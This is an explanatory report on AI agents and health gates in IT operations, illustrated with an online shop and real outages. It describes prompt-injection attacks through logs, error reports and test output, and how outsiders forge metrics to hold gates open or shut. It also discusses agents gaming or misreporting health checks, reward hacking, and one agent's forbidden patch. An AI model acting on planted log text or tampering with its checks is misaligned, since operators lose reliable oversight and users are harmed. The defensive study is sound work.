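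The scope column measures how often an agent changed a service that the incident it cited could not have affected. ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, did this in more than a third of its actions with one model. A gate could block these actions automatically if it had an accurate map of dependencies. But staying within scope was not enough to protect users. RAG, which makes one plan per visit from retrieved data, almost never acted out of scope but still increased the harm by half, while ReAct with the same model acted out of scope far more often and reduced the harm. Each figure averages only three runs, so chance may explain part of the difference, but a gate needs to check what an action does as well as which service it changes.

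Speed mattered too. In one run, Keep-agent identified a service's faulty release and rolled it back three minutes after the fault began. In another run with the same kind of fault, Claude Code identified the affected service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before it chose a rollback, which came too late to take effect before the fault ended. A gate that offered the agent a short list of standard repairs might have prevented that delay.

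The test is deliberately harsher than a normal hour of operation. Tian and colleagues also kept each run below $8, and stronger models are now available. Agents do much better when they face one fault at a time. On SREGym, an earlier test with single faults, the best agent fixed 78.5%. In *SRE-Marathon*, ReAct handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten and none in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. Still, the shop could reasonably let an agent repair an isolated fault and require approval once a second incident opens.

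### Microsoft's "Code Red"

After the Exchange outage, Microsoft began an internal programme called "Code Red" to change how it prevents and handles major failures. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) quotes Anish Agarwal, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that such a declaration freezes unrelated engineering projects and moves all available teams to the priority. Microsoft is in effect sorting work by purpose, as a gate would, by letting repairs go ahead while ordinary projects wait.

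Microsoft wants to resolve future worldwide incidents within an hour. Reuters reports that the company plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyze system health data faster. Other work covers load shedding (turning away some requests so that the rest succeed), dividing traffic by region, and faster recovery. Microsoft said AI agents had no part in the outage.

Using more agents for diagnosis fits the evidence. Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong support for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change systems. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-written theory of the cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Google's AI-generated investigation dashboards are associated with a cut of about 44% in mitigation time for the incidents they support.

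However, diagnosis alone is unlikely to get Microsoft to one hour. A 44% cut would have reduced an 18-hour outage to about ten hours. Much of the delay came after servers began to return, because waiting traffic kept overloading them. Infoblox quotes Microsoft admitting that its automated recovery was not designed for that state. Microsoft eventually applied the fix to large groups of servers at a time, sometimes more than half of a region.

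This is a problem for a gate that limits agents to small, gradual repairs. If an agent had tried the fix on 1% of the servers, the backlog could have overwhelmed them within moments, and the canary test would have failed even though the repair worked at a larger scale. The shop could prepare by testing a full-region recovery, including a way to hold back waiting customers, and letting an engineer start it with one approval. The agent would recognise the situation and have the evidence ready when the engineer arrives.

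## How do agents and gates misread a system's condition?

Agents and gates can misread a system even when nobody has tampered with its signals. A reading may be old or missing, an average may hide the fault, and a check may have stopped working months earlier without anyone noticing. Automation makes these mistakes more serious because an action based on a wrong reading can damage the system and produce more bad readings.

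### Old readings

An out-of-date check started Amazon's outage of October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that several copies of a program, called Enactors, maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Before an Enactor applies a new list of addresses, it checks once that the list is newer than the current one. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check but then ran into long delays, while another applied a much newer list. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer list with its old one, and a clean-up process deleted the old list, leaving DynamoDB with no address. Repeating the check just before each change would probably have prevented this.

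An AI agent can also act on old readings that remain in its conversation history. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent whose chat history stored an automatic alert as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question about software design. The agent replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert, and told the user to change the computer's security settings. A gate should take its own reading, which it can reject by timestamp if it is old, instead of accepting a figure that the agent quotes from earlier in its work.

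### Silence taken for good news

A tool may return an empty result because it found no errors or because it could not check for them. In Wu's system, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days because a macOS security rule blocked them. The same rule blocked the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, which the software recorded as normal. Wu has since made the tools report denied access separately from an empty result.

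Missing data can be a sign of trouble, because a fault may also stop the monitoring. During Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, some customers who ran their monitoring on Google Cloud lost it along with their services. Google's status page was also down, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began, according to a copy of its report posted by the software company Ventrata.

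Suppose the online shop has one hour of incidents a week, and its telemetry disappears during 20% of incident minutes but only 0.1% of healthy ones. An average week then has 12 minutes without telemetry during incidents and 10 at other times. An incident is under way in 0.6% of all minutes, but in about 54% of minutes without telemetry. A gate that treated missing telemetry as a sign of health would be wrong in more than half of those minutes.

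### An accurate reading of the wrong thing

A Google data centre in London lost power on 20 October 2026 even though its voltage sensors were accurate. Google Cloud (2026) explains that the building had two main power feeds. Engineers had disconnected feed B for repairs by opening its circuit breaker, a physical switch. When an underground cable fault cut feed A, a controller should have started the diesel generators. But it measured the voltage on the supply side of feed B's open breaker, where the cable was still live, and so treated the building as having power. The backup controller used the same logic and sensors, so it did not start the generators either. The batteries began to run out after about seven minutes, and customers were disrupted for just over six hours.

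A software gate can make a similar mistake if it tests whether a database is running but not whether the shop's servers can reach it. Load figures can also mislead. Cui, summarising advice by the Amazon engineer David Yanacek, notes that a broken server that rejects requests quickly can attract more traffic than healthy ones, because many load balancers favour the server with the fewest requests in progress. An agent that looked only at load might also send more traffic to the broken server.

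### An average that hides a failing region

An overall error rate can hide a fault in one small region, just as it hid the failures of 1% of customers from the shop's circuit breaker. The rate can also improve while the fault gets worse. Suppose one region receives 200 of the shop's 1,000 requests per second and fails 5% of them, while the other regions have no failures, so the overall error rate is 1%. Later the region fails 20% of its requests, but most customers there have given up and it receives only 20 requests per second. The overall rate is now about 0.5%, and an agent that had just attempted a repair might record the repair as a success. The gate should therefore check each region separately and treat a sudden fall in traffic as a warning.

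### Blaming the wrong change or service

An agent may blame a release for a fault just because the release came shortly before it. Suppose the shop releases a new checkout page at 2 p.m. and orders begin to fail at 2:05. The agent rolls the release back, but the failures continue because the order database has been slowing down since 1:50. The rollback wastes time and removes a good release.

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 500 faults in a practice application to study how agents reach wrong diagnoses. One agent found the faulty service in 90.0% of cases with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79.2% with Qwen3.5-Plus. Two of the researchers read all 154 of its wrong diagnoses and recorded the mistakes in each. The table shows how often some of these mistakes appeared. One diagnosis could contain several.

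| Mistake | Sonnet (50 wrong diagnoses) | Qwen (104 wrong diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Read silence or missing data as health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26.0% | 51.9% |
| Did not look closely enough to find the failing part | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Did not check that the cause came before the symptom | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Blamed the service with the most obvious symptoms | 42.0% | 32.7% |
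| Misread which side of a call a record described | 86.0% | 61.5% |

The last mistake can lead an agent to confuse an effect with its cause. If checkout calls a slow payment service, both look slow, and an agent that misreads the records may try to repair checkout instead of the payment service. Lu and colleagues categorized mistakes only in wrong diagnoses, so their figures don't show how often agents make the same mistakes and still reach the right diagnosis.

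Most of the agents did worse when the cause was far from the symptom. Claude Code, running on Qwen, found 89.5% of faulty services that were two steps from the service raising the alarm, but only 57.1% at five steps. Its failed investigations averaged 63 rounds of queries, compared with 51 for successful ones. A gate could therefore require approval after an unusually long investigation, though Lu and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

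Better data alone won't remove these errors. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gave six models ready-made alerts and information about how the system's parts were connected, and still found 16 common kinds of reasoning failure across 48,000 simulated failures. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found that agents confuse closely related faults, such as a wrong name for a program's installation image and a failure to look up the address of the server that stores it. Both can stop a program from starting, but they need different repairs.

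Extra checks on the diagnosis do help. Lu and colleagues built a prototype that ties an agent's reasoning to evidence and then verifies the result. It raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the agent, model and test. The shop's gate could itself check whether the errors began before the release and, if they did, require human approval before a rollback.

### Checks that have stopped working

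Wu's study covers eight weeks of incidents in one agent system in spring 2026. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 automated tests, plus 827 checks that it followed its own rules. Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator stayed green. These failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by reading the system's output and noticing something wrong.

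For months, 67 of the checks ran no code. The program that ran them looked for their code in one field of a settings file, but the code was in another. It therefore ran nothing, found no errors and recorded 67 passes. Another fault left crashed checks out of the summary, so the system still reported that all its rules held. A monitoring script also stopped and stayed down for seven days because nothing was monitoring it.

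Before relying on a new check, the operators deliberately break the rule it is meant to protect, confirm that the check fails, and undo the damage. One check kept passing after its rule was broken, and Wu found the 67 empty checks while investigating it.

An AI model can also turn a broken signal into a convincing but false report. In one incident, a formatting error filled a cache with error messages instead of the summaries of a user's notes that a nightly job expected. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and sent it to the user as a routine update. A gate should therefore read measurements directly rather than rely on a model's summary of them.

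Wu also examined whether existing checks could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They could not have fully prevented any, but might have given partial warning of two. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. Wu studied only failures that the existing checks had missed, so the first result is weaker evidence against those checks than it seems. The operators classified the incidents themselves, with help from an AI model, and other systems may fail differently. Still, 12 of the 15 involved a kind of problem that no check had covered, so more checks of the existing kinds would not have caught them.

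### How health checks can enlarge an outage

Many systems automatically stop using a server that fails a health check. This works well when one server is broken, but it can make an outage worse when the check is wrong or when every server fails for the same reason. Conventional automation worsened two well-documented outages this way, and an AI agent acting on the same signals could do the same.

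At Amazon, engineers had restored DynamoDB's addresses by 2:25 a.m. on 20 October 2025, but the outage had left a backlog in the systems that start new servers. From 5:30 a.m., this backlog caused a new failure in AWS's network load balancers:

1. The health-check system brought new servers into service before their network settings had fully arrived.
2. Some health checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy.
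3. Automation removed this healthy capacity from use, restored it when the next check succeeded, and removed it again when another check failed.
4. The constant switching put extra load on the health-check system, which slowed down and delayed further checks.
5. The delays triggered an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service.
6. Where too little capacity remained, customers' connections failed.

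Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy capacity to service and ended the connection errors. They kept it off until 2:09 p.m. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks trigger a failover.

In Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, the health readings were correct, but the automatic response to them suited a local fault and this one was global. Facebook (2021) describes what happened:

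1. During routine maintenance, someone ran a command meant to assess the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. It disconnected the whole backbone instead.
2. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, lost contact with the data centres.
4. Facebook had designed each DNS site to treat this as a sign of an unhealthy connection and to stop advertising its route to the internet. Every site did so.
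5. The DNS servers still worked, but nobody could reach them. This broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate and repair outages.
6. The engineers' remote access was down too, so they had to go to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

Withdrawing one faulty site is sensible because users can reach the others, but when every site withdraws at once, users can't reach any. Facebook's apps would have failed without the backbone anyway, but the withdrawals made the outage worse by disabling repair tools. The outage lasted at least six hours.

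A limit on automatic removal can stop such a loop from removing too much capacity. If servers are running at utilisation u and must stay below u_max, automation can remove at most a share f = 1 − u / u_max of them. With a ceiling of 90%, the shop's agents could remove 16 of its 50 checkout servers at 60% load, but only five at 80%. Once that limit is reached, the gate should keep suspect servers in use and call an engineer. Sites that can't contact one another would need a fixed rule instead, such as one that a few sites never withdraw.

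### What should a gate do when its signal disappears?

A gate that fails closed blocks actions when it has no usable signal, while one that fails open allows them. Failing closed can stop a whole service. In Google Cloud's June 2025 outage, the faulty check on usage limits rejected requests worldwide. Google (2025) reports that bypassing the check let most regions recover within two hours. Google then planned to redesign the check to fail open. A wrong signal can also block repairs. At the London data centre, the controller blocked staff from switching remotely to another power supply because it still detected voltage on feed B.

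Failing open suits a usage limit because wrongly allowing a request usually does little harm. It also suits a load balancer when every server fails its health check. AWS's *Health checks for your target groups* explains that the load balancer then sends traffic to all of them. If the checks are wrong, customers still get through, and if the servers really are broken, the requests would have failed anyway. But failing open would be dangerous for an agent trying to delete data.

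Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, prefers a third option where possible, which it calls "fail stale". If a new configuration is unreadable, the system keeps using the last one that worked. If it has no working version, it fails open or closed, whichever engineers chose in advance for that case. Cloudflare adopted this approach after two outages in late 2025, which lasted about 130 and 25 minutes according to its *Code Orange* (2025).

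This approach suits a gate's rules but not its readings. Yesterday's thresholds are probably still right, but yesterday's error rate is no help in deciding whether a drain is safe now. Without a current reading, the gate has to fall back on the action's purpose, reversibility and blast radius:

| Requested action | Answer with no health signal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a new product page | Wait | A delay does little harm |
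| Turn off a feature released minutes ago | Allow, and tell an engineer | It is easy to reverse, and waiting could prolong a fault |
| Restart one of 50 checkout servers | Allow once | A mistake affects 2% of capacity |
| Drain a group of servers | Ask a human | The other groups may be overloaded |
| Delete old order records | Refuse | Nobody can undo it |

Asking a human works only if the request gets through. In one of Wu's incidents, the agent system's gateway was down for nine hours while three separate alarms failed, one because a quiet-hours filter also silenced the emergency channel. Cloudflare used its own products to secure its systems, so a network-wide outage could lock out its engineers. The company built backup access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 people in April 2026. The shop should likewise run its gate and alarms separately from the servers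 they protect.

A gate must also detect invalid data. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. During the October 2025 outage, the system returned invalid data instead, so the bypass wasn't triggered and legitimate customers lost access to the Support Center for almost three hours. The shop's gate should treat impossible values, such as an error rate above 100%, as missing data.

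### How can operators test a gate before relying on it?

Replaying past incidents tests a gate without putting the live system at risk. Engineers feed the gate recorded telemetry and a set of actions, then compare its decisions with what they now know was safe. For each decision, the gate must receive only data that had arrived by that moment, or the test will make it look better than it is. The recordings should also include ordinary days, to show how often the gate would block harmless work.

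Google tests its agents every night against recent incidents, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Engineers confirm or correct a suggested record of how they mitigated each incident, which supplies reliable answers for later tests. Google also uses expert-checked answers to calibrate a larger set labelled by software. But replaying past incidents can't show how the system would have responded to an action that nobody took.

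The shop can also run the gate in shadow mode, as Prime Video planned to do with its risk model, and have engineers work out afterwards which actions were safe. Wu's system similarly phases in software that corrects its configuration. The software first only sends alerts, then does dry runs, and makes changes only after a week without discrepancies. A week may be too short for a health gate. If incidents start at random about once a week, there is a 37% chance that none will start during a one-week trial, compared with 2% for a four-week trial.

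The results need separate counts of false stops and false goes. Suppose the shop's gate judges 1,000 actions in shadow mode, ten of which are unsafe. It would have blocked eight of the unsafe actions and 30 of the safe ones. The gate is right 96.8% of the time, but a gate that allowed everything would be right 99% of the time. The separate rates are much more informative:

- **False stops:** 30 of 990 safe actions, or 3%.
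- **False goes:** 2 of 10 unsafe actions, or 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%.

The shop should also count how often the gate asks a human, because a gate could avoid both errors by asking every time.

The shop can create the missing dangerous cases by injecting faults into a test copy of the system. It could stop the collector, freeze the request count at an old value, replace readings with zeros or make one region fail. It should also test faults in pairs, and ten kinds of fault make only 45 pairs. The London outage occurred only because one feed was disconnected when the other was cut, and a generator test six days earlier had not exposed the problem.

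These tests cover only what people think to try. Facebook had long practised taking whole regions offline, which helped it restart safely in 2021, but it had never simulated the loss of its backbone. Wu's operators tested their defences against 16 kinds of sabotage, including known incidents and suspected blind spots. The defences caught all 16 only after the operators fixed weaknesses that the first attempt exposed.

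Testing has to continue after the gate goes live, because a working check can stop working. With execution turned off, the shop could send its gate a daily request that the gate should refuse, such as a drain at the evening peak. If the gate allowed it, an engineer would get an alert. A daily test for each of Wu's 67 empty checks would have exposed them within a day.

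## Can outsiders forge the signals that steer an agent?

Outsiders can forge some health signals without breaking in, because the system records much of what they send it. Suppose a stranger tries to log in to the online shop with a made-up username. The login service writes the username into an error message, which an agent later reads while investigating failed logins. The stranger can therefore choose what the misleading message says and when it appears, whereas ordinary faults mislead agents only by accident.

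### Which parts of telemetry do strangers write?

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists log fields that an attacker can fill in, including the requested web address, the browser name sent with the request, submitted form contents and attempted usernames. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) adds the names of files in cloud storage. Cloud providers record these values word for word, as they should, because investigators need to know exactly what a visitor sent.

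SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes a Cloudflare firewall that blocks a hostile request but still records its full text in logs that an agent may read. Some monitoring services also accept reports from anyone. Sentry, which collects error reports from apps, gives its customers a key that can only send reports. Customers put this key in public web pages so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose keys would let an outsider send false reports.

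Test results can carry strangers' text too. *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a customer's note that ended up in a website test's failure message and reached an agent that sorts such failures. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, although the other barriers around the agent held. Bilal and colleagues warn that tickets, runbooks and chat transcripts must never directly authorise a privileged action.

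### False explanations in the logs

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the most thorough test of this threat to operations agents. The attacker could use only the public side of an application and knew nothing about the agent behind it. The attacker sent requests that caused errors, so that the logs recorded a false explanation of the errors and a harmful proposed repair.

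The researchers tried three harmful repairs: installing software from an untrusted source, returning to a version with known security flaws, and weakening a security setting. They tested each repair with two agent designs, two models and three practice applications, running each of the 36 combinations five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent's final repair was the one the attacker wanted. Even the most resistant pairing of agent and model chose it in 82.2% of its trials. These figures include repairs that the agent only recommended, so a gate could still have stopped some of them.

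The attack worked less often when the logs held less text. It succeeded 82% of the time on the hotel-booking application, which logged only the addresses of requests, in an encoding that garbled the planted words, and 97% of the time on the social network.

Ten standard prompt injections, in which planted text orders a model to drop its instructions, all failed against the application, agent and model that had been easiest to fool. In 53.6% of runs, the agent recognised the text as hostile. A false explanation is harder to recognise because it offers the cause and remedy the agent is looking for, without asking it to abandon its task. Two of the three injection detectors tested missed every false explanation, and the third caught 15%.

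The agents also made the false explanations more convincing. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the social network's web server and added it to the attacker's story. An engineer who sees a correct version number that no outsider should know may well approve the repair.

### Do newer models resist?

The two models in the USENIX study, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are old. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models in April 2026 on 32 hostile log entries and similar records, five times each. The table shows how often five of the eight models ran the planted command when asked to investigate and fix problems, and when told only to report.

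| Model | Asked to fix | Told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 ran some other dangerous command in 19.4% of the trials where it could make fixes, although it looks safe here. Four months later, Tenet reported a 90% attack success rate against Claude Code running the same model, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. In the attack, the agent read a log of blocked requests and changed the settings that direct a website's visitors and email.

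Shah used a fixed set of attacks, whereas Tenet had another AI agent rewrite its attack after each refusal until the target complied. The agent software also differed, and Tenet sells protection against such attacks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that resists every attack in a fixed test may not resist somebody who keeps trying. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are already developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents will read them.

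Instructing an agent only to report protects most models, but the agent then can't repair anything. A general warning to ignore untrusted data is weaker. In Tenet's earlier tests, attacks through Sentry reports succeeded 85% of the time, and agents ran the planted code even when given such a warning.

### Removing what users wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes users' text before the agent sees it:

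1. Before the agent goes live, the defender sends a harmless marker through every public input of the application.
2. The software searches all logs, metrics and traces for the marker, which shows where users' text can appear.
3. A language model writes a template for each kind of affected record, and labels the fields that users control.
4. When the agent later asks for telemetry, the software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral names such as "User#12".

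The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused fifty errors. Engineers keep access to the original records.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. To test whether the defence made an agent less effective, they gave it 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each. The agent completed 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it.

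The small difference is encouraging, but the 12 tasks covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrong network port, and neither depends on what a customer typed. If the shop's checkout crashed whenever an address contained an apostrophe, the agent would see fifty failures from fifty differently numbered addresses, because the defence would have removed the apostrophe, the only clue they shared. The software could keep a harmless description of each field, such as its length and the kinds of character in it, though the researchers didn't test this.

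The defence also depends on finding every input. A new release can add a log message that no template covers, so the shop would need to repeat the search after each one. The defence does nothing about a poisoned tool or a forged support ticket.

### Holding a gate open

A forger who wants a harmful action to go ahead has to get it past the gate as well as persuade the agent. This is easiest if the gate uses a language model to read the logs. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, records of attacks that included a false claim of authority, and it labelled 68% of them harmless. Warning the model that log fields were untrusted cut this to 15%, but adding a rule that restricted its answers to a fixed list raised it to 33%. Across all attacks and tasks, the attacks' average success rate was 26.6% with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. Planted text has no effect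 on a gate that calculates an error rate with ordinary code.

Outsiders can still change a health metric by sending artificial traffic. In the USENIX study, an alert fired after more than 100 errors in 60 seconds, and the attacker's own requests were enough to trigger it. With a gate like Google's Actus, which permits a repair only if there is an open incident, an outsider could supply both the incident and the false remedy. Requiring an incident that the agent didn't open wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker's requests would have triggered it.

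The gate should therefore also restrict what each repair may contain. The shop could allow rollbacks only to versions it has run recently that have no known security flaws. It could also refuse software from unfamiliar sources and any change that weakens security settings. All three harmful repairs in the study would break these rules, however convincing the explanation.

A forger may also want to hide a real fault so that an agent keeps making changes. Suppose a bad release makes 2% of requests fail at 3 a.m., when the shop receives 1,000 requests a second. The burn rate is 20, above the alert threshold of 14.4. If someone adds 400 successful requests a second, perhaps by loading the front page repeatedly, the error rate falls to 1.43% and the burn rate to 14.3. The alert does not fire, even though the same number of customers have failed requests.

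### Holding a gate shut

Making a healthy system look unhealthy takes far less traffic, because errors are normally rare. If the shop has no errors at 3 a.m., 15 failing requests a second would push the burn rate above 14.4. If traffic stayed at that level, the 30-day error budget would be used up in two days. Thurgood lists load tests and penetration testers (people hired to attack a system) among the things that can use up a budget without harming the users it is meant to protect.

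An attacker who knows of a security flaw could forge signs of poor system health to keep the gate closed and delay the patch. An organization can't assess the risk of that delay as if attacks came at random, because whoever is forging the signals may be preparing to exploit the flaw. Google's example policy exempts security fixes from its halt on releases, and a health gate should also let them through, subject to a short set of tests and a person's approval.

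Circuit breakers have a similar weakness, because one failed trial call reopens the breaker. If the trial calls are ordinary customer requests and a forger sends half of the traffic, there is only a 12.5% chance that three in a row come from real customers. The shop should use its own requests for these trials.

A forger might delay repairs even without closing the gate. In *SREGym* (2026), unrelated noise in the system made every pairing of agent and model less successful at diagnosis. The researchers added the noise, but an attacker could create misleading symptoms to hinder diagnosis.

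The shop could ignore some of the errors that strangers cause most easily, such as requests for pages that don't exist. But it would then miss a release that broke the shop's own links, so it also needs signals that are harder to forge.

### Signals that a stranger can't easily move

The same outsider may be able to forge two signals even if they fail independently. Checking failed calls at the load balancer against customer complaints helps when a metrics collector breaks, but anyone can fake both by sending bad requests and then complaining about them. To guard against forgery, the second signal should come from a source outsiders can't write to.

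*CrossCheck* (2026) uses this kind of redundancy to check the inputs to a network's central controller. It compares them with readings from the routers, which partly duplicate one another because traffic leaving one end of a link should arrive at the other. It detects incorrect inputs reliably, with almost no false alarms. The shop could similarly compare its error rate with the number of payments its bank confirms.

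| Signal | Making a healthy shop look ill | Making a failing shop look healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate over all requests | 15 failing requests a second | 400 successful requests a second |
| Share of signed-in customers with an error | Many accounts | Many accounts |
| Payments confirmed by the bank | Actually disrupting sales | Buying things |
| The shop's own test purchases | Actually disrupting the shop | Recognising the tests and letting only them succeed |

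If errors rise while payments stay normal for that time of day, artificial traffic is a likely cause, and the gate can refer changes to an engineer instead of blocking them all. If payments fall while the error rate looks normal, the gate should become stricter.

Test purchases are a more direct check. On the CASE Podcast, Alex Bramley, a reliability engineer at Google, describes programs that load a shop's front page, find an item, put it in the basket and pay with a fake card that the system recognises. The shop should count the results of these tests separately, so that a flood of other requests can't dilute them. But test purchases are slow to reveal small faults. With one test every ten seconds, a fault that breaks 2% of purchases has a 55% chance of causing no test failures in the first five minutes and a 3% chance of causing none in half an hour.

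The shop can also limit how much one sender affects a metric. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking whether a single customer, key or source dominates a reading, and whether the number of events received matches the number sent. If the shop counted at most one failure per sender per minute, the attacker sending 15 bad requests a second would need about 900 addresses instead of one to have the same effect. Someone who controls a large network of hijacked computers has that many, so the limit makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

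If the flood is large enough to slow the shop for real customers, the bad reading is accurate. The gate should then stop ordinary changes but still allow actions against the flood, such as blocking its senders.

### Keeping track of where text came from

An agent that needs to read customers' text can still do so if the system keeps track of which words came from outside. Manivannan and Alharthi propose separating the fields the cloud provider fills in from those a client supplies. The system would shorten and mark the client's fields before a model sees them, and would never use them in raw form to link events. Their prototype groups events by provider-written fields, but it passes client text to the model without shortening or marking it.

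The gate could use the same labels. If a stranger could have written all the evidence for a repair, the gate would send the request to an engineer and show where the evidence came from. Keeping every log entry for this purpose would be expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, labels and hashes (short codes that show whether the original has changed), with pointers to the full text.

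An agent must keep the labels when it summarises evidence for another agent. In Tenet's demonstration, Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false error report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own finding. A coding agent accepted Seer's answer and ran the attacker's program. If Seer had kept the report's label in its answer, a gate could have treated the remedy as an outsider's suggestion and required approval before it ran.

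## When would an agent tamper with the signals that gate it?

An agent may already have permission to edit the code, tests and monitoring settings that produce a health signal, whereas an outsider has to get false data into it. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to release ten changes by Friday. The checkout is failing 1.5% of requests, so the burn rate is 15, above the limit of 14.4, and the gate is closed. The agent could find and repair the fault, or it could change the rule that decides which requests count as failures. Leaving out one failure in twenty would lower the burn rate to 14.25 and open the gate without making the checkout any healthier.

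### How the incentive arises

The agent's two options follow different causal paths to a reward, such as the score that its training gives for a finished task:

- Repair: action → health of the checkout → reported error rate → open gate → finished task → reward
- Tampering: action → reported error rate → open gate → finished task → reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use diagrams of this kind in *Agent Incentives* to work out what an agent could gain by controlling. They proved that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to the agent's reward. The reported error rate lies on such a path. If the shop removes the arrow that runs directly from the agent's action to the reported error rate, the agent can change that rate only by changing the health of the checkout.

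This works only if the diagram includes every arrow. An agent with no access to the monitoring settings may still write the checkout's code, which may produce the log entries used to count failures. It may also be able to turn away the customers whose requests fail. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships and can't compare the strength of different incentives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper, notes that an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but can't prove that one exists.

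An agent can also distort a signal by accident. If it deletes old logs to free disk space, the error count may fall. The gate would then open on a false reading, so the shop needs to protect its signals even from an agent with no incentive to tamper.

### When does tampering pay?

Let G be the agent's gain from an open gate, c the effort of tampering, q the chance that someone detects it, and P the penalty if they do. Tampering pays better than leaving the gate closed when

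G > c + q × P

The agent can usually attempt an honest repair as well. Suppose a finished task earns one point. A repair has a 40% chance of success and takes effort worth 0.1 points, so it is worth 0.3 points on average. Tampering works 90% of the time and takes effort worth 0.05 points, so it is worth 0.85 points before any penalty. Repair is the better option only if the expected penalty, q × P, exceeds 0.55 points. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.1 points if the shop detects half of all tampering, or 5.5 points if it detects one case in ten.

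The incentive to tamper is stronger when the agent is stuck. If it has no chance of repairing the fault, its best honest option is to stop and earn nothing. If tampering is then detected one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 8.5 points to deter it. Test evidence fits this pattern. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions.

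The incentive to tamper can shape an agent's behaviour even if the agent never makes this calculation. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, behaviour that earns more reward becomes more frequent. If tampering scored better during training, the agent may keep doing it later, even when nobody rewards it. The models in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) received no reward for their test scores, yet some cheated to raise them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that they had learned to do so in training. The shop therefore can't assume that its agent is safe just because the shop doesn't reward it for opening the gate.

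### Four ways to make a system look healthier

An agent can make a failing system look healthy by changing the measure, choosing what gets measured, timing its actions around the check, or misreporting the result. Detecting each of these requires a different kind of evidence.

| Behaviour | Example at the shop | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the measure | The agent redefines which requests count as failures | A separate count at the load balancer |
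| Choosing what gets measured | The agent runs only the tests that it expects to pass | A list of required tests that the agent can't edit |
| Timing actions around the check | The agent starts a heavy job just after a reading | Checks at random times |
| Misreporting | The agent tells an engineer that the tests passed when they failed | The test system's own record |

An agent can change the measure by altering either the gate's rule or the data the gate receives. Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction for rewards in their earlier paper. They imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have reached its destination and stops driving. The rule that rewards arrival is unchanged, but its input is false. Similarly, protecting the shop's threshold of 14.4 does not protect the error rate that the gate compares with it.

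They also point out that an agent has less reason to falsify information it needs itself. If the shop's agent uses the gate's error rate to diagnose faults, falsifying that rate will mislead the agent's own repairs. But if only the gate uses the rate, the agent can falsify it and still see the true state of the system elsewhere. A signal that only the gate uses therefore needs especially strict protection.

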